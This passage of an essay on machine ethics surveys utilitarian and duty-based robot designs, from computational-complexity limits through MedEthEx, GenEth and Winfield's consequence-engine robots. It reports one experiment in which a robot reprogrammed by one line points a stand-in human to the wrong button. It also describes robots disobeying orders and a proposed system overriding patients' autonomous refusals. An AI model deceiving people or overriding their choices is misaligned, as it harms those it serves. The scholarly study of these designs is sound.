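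In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Stenseke (2023) makes the objection more exact by asking how the work grows with the size of the problem. He first imagines a machine that can instantly look up the value of any outcome. Picking the best of n single actions then takes only n lookups. But actions can combine, and giving aspirin and calling an ambulance together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. With n actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and many more if the order matters. Four actions allow 15 combinations or 64 ordered plans. Twenty actions allow about a million combinations or 6.6 billion billion ordered plans, and a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to check all the ordered ones.

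Real machines also have to predict outcomes. Utilibot would use Bayesian networks, in which exact calculation is NP-hard. This means that no known method can solve every case without the time required growing extremely fast as the networks get larger. Even approximation is NP-hard in general. Some networks are much easier, such as a simple chain of causes, and one fast approximation works if no probability is too close to zero. That condition is a problem for a safety robot because the worst household disasters are very rare.

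Utilibot 1.0 would avoid some of these problems by operating in a laboratory full of sensors, where it could observe everything relevant. Version 2.0 would have to act on incomplete information. Stenseke reports that finding the best plan under those conditions is undecidable if the plan has no time limit, so no algorithm can do it in every case. With a time limit, the problem is solvable but generally intractable.

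Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results supporting this are mostly worst-case, though, and they apply to human utilitarians too. They don't show how well a good approximation would work in an ordinary kitchen. In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), he argues for developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices they will take part in.

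*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) examines what a machine with limited computing power should leave out. It distinguishes breadth, the number of people or groups a machine represents separately plus the links between them, from depth, the number of steps it looks ahead. In the paper's simplest model, the computation a decision requires is roughly proportional to breadth times depth, so doubling the breadth about halves the depth possible with a fixed amount of computation. If a robot went from serving one user to serving two who affect each other, its breadth would rise from 1 to 3, and it could look only about a third as far ahead.

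In one example, looking too few steps ahead reverses the decision. A moderator of an online network can sanction only two extremists, or can also sanction the person who connects them to two moderates. Sanctioning that person too reduces polarization at first but causes resentment later.

| Steps considered | Extremists only | Extremists and connector | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 | Both |
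| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 | Extremists only |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 | Extremists only |

Too little breadth leads to the same mistake. If the machine groups the connector with the extremists, it has to treat all three alike and can't choose the better option. This is difficult for utilitarian machines because utilitarianism requires them to count everyone and consider all later effects, and both use the same computing power.

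### Robots that simulated the consequences

Physical robots that predict consequences eventually appeared, but in much simpler surroundings than a home. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Alan Winfield describes a robot with a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings that runs as it moves. The robot simulates each possible next action. If a nearby human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that leaves the human least unsafe.

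Winfield's team used a second robot to stand in for a human and marked out a virtual hole that only the ethical robot had the location of. Every time the second robot headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its own route and moved into the way, which made the second robot turn aside.

The researchers then added another "human", so that two were heading for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had time to save at least one, but it sometimes started towards one, detected the other and changed course until it was too late for both. Each change may have looked best at that moment. Its rule did not account for time already spent on a rescue, and the team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between the two.

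Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to small humanoid robots and explicitly aimed at consequentialist ethics. About once a second, a separate "Ethical Layer" simulated a handful of options and scored them. An option's score depended only on the human's safety if the option endangered the human, and otherwise on the robot's own safety and its obedience to orders. In four experiments, the robot avoided danger, entered it when ordered to, blocked the human's way to a dangerous spot, and disobeyed an order so that it could block the human. To prevent needless switching, the robot intervened only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. These experiments had only one endangered "human", so they didn't test whether this threshold would stop the dithering. Taken literally,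 the rule might make things worse, because two equally good rescues would be tied and the robot would begin neither.

These robots predicted consequences without being utilitarian, because they put human safety first instead of adding up everyone's good. Winfield thinks consequences are easier to build on than duties or virtues, since a simulation can estimate them. Stenseke cites contrary evidence from a 2020 analysis by Felix Lindner and colleagues, in which checking a plan against deontological rules took time proportional to the plan's length, while checking it against utilitarianism was intractable in general. Both can be right, because Winfield's robots chose among a few movements in a small arena, where there was little to predict, while Lindner's result concerns how the work grows as plans get more complicated.

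Accurate prediction is also not enough to make a robot good. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had a robot watch a second robot, again standing in for a human, choose between two buttons. Only the watching robot had information about which button brought a reward. It could do nothing, go to either button or point at either one, and it predicted the result of each option for both robots. The experimenters then changed the single line of code that scored the predicted results.

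| Version | What the line scored | "Human" heads for the right button | "Human" heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's result | Does nothing | Points to the right one |
| Competitive | The robot's own result | Goes to the right one itself | Goes to the right one itself |
| Aggressive | The human's result, times −1 | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

In terms of Gips's weighted sum, the ethical robot is an altruist, the competitive robot is an egoist, and the aggressive robot gives the human a weight of −1. The robot playing the human always followed the pointing, so the experiment doesn't show how easily such a machine would fool a person. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent this kind of misuse and that laws and regulation will be needed. Better predictions would have made all three versions more effective, including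 the aggressive one.

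## Why the Andersons turned from one sum to several duties

Jeremy and Utilibot both depended on estimates that are hard to make reliably. But the Andersons gave up on utilitarianism because they thought even a utilitarian machine with perfect estimates would sometimes recommend the wrong action.

Anderson and colleagues thought that hedonistic act utilitarianism passed three of their four tests (consistency, completeness and practicality) but failed the fourth, agreement with expert intuition. They gave the example that it could permit killing one person to save five.

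Suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. If a user of Jeremy gives each death the worst possible score, killing the visitor totals −1.6 and refraining totals −8, so Jeremy recommends killing him.

A scale without Jeremy's fixed limits wouldn't help. If each death scored −1000, letting five patients die would still be five times as bad as killing the visitor. To reverse the result, the user would have to count the visitor's death as more than five times as bad as each patient's, and then the program would no longer count everyone equally.

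A utilitarian can reply that the surgeon might get caught, and that people would then avoid hospitals. In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, Pontier and Hoorn (2012) add that people who could accept this killing would probably find other killings more acceptable. The intuition against it may therefore increase total welfare. This argument is plausible for people, but a programmer might be able to build a machine that killed only when doing so increased total welfare.

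### Who is wronged?

In the film *I, Robot*, a robot rescues a detective with a 45 percent chance of survival instead of a girl with an 11 percent chance. Trying to save the girl would have had the higher expected utility only if her survival was worth more than about 4.1 times as much as his. In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, Grau (2010) suggests that the detective's real complaint is that the robot calculated at all.

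The philosopher Bernard Williams had made a similar complaint about people. He wrote that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and first checks that morality permits him to favor his wife, has "one thought too many". The philosopher Susan Wolf argued that a moral saint would hardly have a life of their own. Grau finds these objections powerful against human utilitarians, but a designer could avoid them by building a robot without personal projects to sacrifice. He warns that it might be wrong to give a robot such projects and then make it set them aside.

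The visitor has a different objection, which is that he is a separate person and the five patients' gains do nothing to compensate him. Redesigning the robot doesn't change that. Grau concludes that machines should not use utilitarianism to decide how to treat people or to advise people on how to treat each other, which counts against both Jeremy and Utilibot. He thinks utilitarianism might still suit how sentient robots without individual identities treat each other.

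### Ross's duties and W.D.

The Andersons turned to Ross's prima facie duties, with justice and self-improvement added to the basic five. Because avoiding harm and doing good are separate duties, a program can give more weight to avoiding harm, which could protect the visitor.

Ross offered no method for settling conflicts between duties except intuition. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson give the example of someone who has promised to clean their elderly parents' gutters when a friend to whom they owe a favor calls because her car has broken down. Anderson and colleagues admit that without a way to choose between duties, Ross's theory can fail all four tests. It is then a worse starting point for a programmer than utilitarianism, because the duties give contradictory advice and no final answer, and people can pick whichever duty suits them.

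The Andersons first attempted a solution with W.D., Jeremy's companion program. The user rated how far each action satisfied or violated each duty. The program multiplied each rating by a weight for that duty, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. It could adjust the weights when its answer differed from the user's judgment. W.D. used a weighted sum, as Gips had, but applied the weights to duties instead of people.

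### How MedEthEx learned a rule

The Andersons and Armen dropped the weighted sum when they built MedEthEx, a medical advice program. It dealt with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

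Each action gets a score from −2 to +2 on each duty. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. The harm at stake can be none, some or severe, and the benefit also has three levels, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The researchers gave the program the answers to four of them. The scores below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

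| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumors | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, because the patient denies having cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

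The program used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit every correct example and no incorrect one. The incorrect examples were the same four cases with the actions swapped. MedEthEx learned that one action supersedes another if any of these conditions holds, where Δ means the first action's score minus the second's:

- Δautonomy ≥ 3
- Δnonmaleficence ≥ −1, Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
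- Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
- Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

The health worker should try again only if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. Under this rule, the worker accepts the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases, including all nine in which it is fully autonomous.

Anderson and Anderson describe a case outside the training set in which a patient refuses, on religious grounds, an antibiotic that would probably prevent some mild complications. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy and −1 on each of the other two duties. Trying again to persuade the patient scores −1 on autonomy and +1 on each of the others. The differences in favor of accepting are therefore +3 on autonomy and −2 on each of the other duties. An autonomy difference of 3 is enough for accepting to supersede trying again.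 The reverse differences meet none of the conditions for trying again to supersede accepting.

The Andersons report that the rule gives the correct answer in all 14 cases the program had not seen. They took the correct answers from a 1989 book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the judgment of their project's ethicist. The result therefore shows that the program generalized as those ethicists would, but not that the ethicists were right.

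The Andersons kept some of Bentham's arithmetic. The score for a duty was meant to reflect how intensely an action satisfied or violated it, for how long, and for how many people.

### Why not use fixed weights?

Anderson and colleagues argue that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties relate to each other, and their four training cases support this. If n, b and a are the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, accepting the religious refusal of the antibiotic requires 3a > 4(n + b), and trying again with the chemotherapy patient requires n + b > a. Both can be true only if a is negative, but the other two cases together require a to be positive, so no set of weights gives all four answers.

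This problem comes partly from the scoring scale, though, which stops at 2. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would match the learned rule in all 18 cases.

Pontier and Hoorn did use fixed weights. They wanted to maximize everyone's total utility, but thought that calculating every consequence would take too much computing power, so they used the duties to estimate the total. They set the weights at 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for nonmaleficence and 0.52 for beneficence, and tested the program on six cases.

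The program agreed with the experts on all six cases, but the religious refusal of the life-saving antibiotic needed an extra rule that added 2 points to any action that fully respected autonomy. Without that rule, trying again to persuade the patient would have scored 0.76 and accepting the refusal −0.26. The rule has the same effect as raising the top autonomy score.

This agreement is weak evidence that duties are a good estimate of utility. The "experts" were again Buchanan and Brock's book, and Pontier and Hoorn chose weights to fit the ranking of duties in the Andersons' rule. The facial surgery case also came out right only narrowly, since a beneficence weight of 0.50 instead of 0.52 would have produced a tie.

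### Do experts solve the measurement problem?

MedEthEx avoids the hardest measurements. It compares each duty with a threshold, so nobody has to say in general how much harm equals how much autonomy. It considers only one patient, so nobody has to compare two people's well-being either. The Andersons chose medicine partly because health workers would probably have the information needed to judge the scores.

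But someone still has to choose the scores, and one point can decide a life-or-death case. Pontier and Hoorn question whether the religious patient is under outside pressure, such as from a religious leader. If his doctor thinks he is, accepting his decision scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2, and MedEthEx recommends trying again to change his mind.

In 2018, Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* raised a similar problem about a robot that must decide whether to report a patient who refuses medication. The Andersons scored reporting as a violation of autonomy, and they relied on experts' intuitions for the scores as well as the answers. Hooker and Kim disagree with the scoring because reporting a refusal doesn't by itself stop the patient from doing anything they plan to do. If Hooker and Kim are right, the autonomy scores are wrong, and the small benefit of the medication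 is enough to justify reporting.

Hooker and Kim also imagine a company that could raise its share price by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh their gains. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people would profit from violating it.

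This is a good objection to a weighted sum like W.D.'s. It has less force against MedEthEx, where a large enough difference in autonomy decides the case whatever else is at stake. But MedEthEx's rule covers only cases in which a patient refuses treatment. It was never trained on a case in which many people gain from one person's loss, the kind of case that led the Andersons to reject utilitarianism.

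Hooker and Kim argue more broadly that intuitions are unreliable and respond to irrelevant details. They cite evidence that ethicists' intuitions are no better than other people's, but they acknowledge that this research mostly studied whether ethicists live by their beliefs. They propose instead to test whether everyone could act on the same reasons and whether an action interferes with other people's plans. Among the actions that pass both tests, the machine must choose one that it can rationally expect to maximize utility.

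### A defense of the utilitarian machine

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, argue that the Andersons beg the question. The Andersons favor several duties partly because these allow "needed exceptions" to a single principle, but the two sides disagree about whether those exceptions are needed. If the experts' intuitions are wrong, a theory doesn't need correcting just because it disagrees with them.

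Lucas and Comstock defend a machine whose only duty is to produce good enough expected welfare. They call it HedonMed and compare it with EthEl, the Andersons' eldercare robot, which applies MedEthEx's rule to medication reminders. HedonMed would calculate when it could and use rules of thumb when it lacked time or information. At first the two would make much the same decisions, but later HedonMed might override a patient's fully autonomous refusal for the sake of the patient's welfare, which EthEl would never do.

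Their account of "good enough" is unclear. They define an adequate choice as one that makes some people happier without causing anyone unhappiness, which would protect the surgeon's visitor. But they also say that a doctor should leave one patient in mild pain if another needs the drug to survive, even though this causes the first patient some unhappiness. If small losses like this are acceptable, they need another reason to forbid the surgeon from killing the visitor.

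HedonMed also depends partly on intuition, because it would avoid any decision so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch the machine off. On the measurement problem, Lucas and Comstock reply that a duty-based system needs numbers too, and that patients can usually rate their pain from 1 to 10 when a doctor asks. HedonMed would need far more than that, including full information about a patient's body and mind. Lucas and Comstock accept that the technology doesn't exist and recommend duty-like rules until it does, so the two sides would build similar machines for now.

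### GenEth and later practice

The Andersons later built GenEth, which starts without a list of duties. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) explains that an ethicist enters cases and says which action is right in each. If two cases look identical but have opposite answers, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must add a missing feature or a finer scale.

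GenEth used six driving cases to learn a rule for when a car should take control from its driver. Under this rule, an action is preferable if it does better at either keeping the car in its lane or preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian. Taking control would keep the car in its lane, while leaving her in control would protect the pedestrian. Each action is then preferable to the other, so the rule fails the Andersons' own consistency test. They expected further cases to refine it.

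They also gave five ethicists 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with GenEth's rules in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent, and on each question a majority agreed. But 60 percent of the questions came from the training cases, and one ethicist worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent.

The Andersons proposed keeping machines out of areas where experts have no consensus. Susan Anderson later made an exception for driverless cars. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, she argued that the public should help decide what the cars do in potentially fatal situations. Her reason, which a utilitarian could also give, was that people might then accept the cars and fewer people would die overall.

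By 2025 and 2026, developers were mostly guiding language models with written values and training them to use judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), for example, lists faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets, and models need judgment where instructions don't cover a case. This is closer to Ross's list of duties than to Bentham's sum. But anyone can read MedEthEx's four conditions and check a case by hand, whereas a language model's way of settling conflicts is spread across a trained network. Michael Anderson raised this worry about deep learning in 2021, saying it was hard to see how anyone could ever guarantee that such systems would behave ethically.
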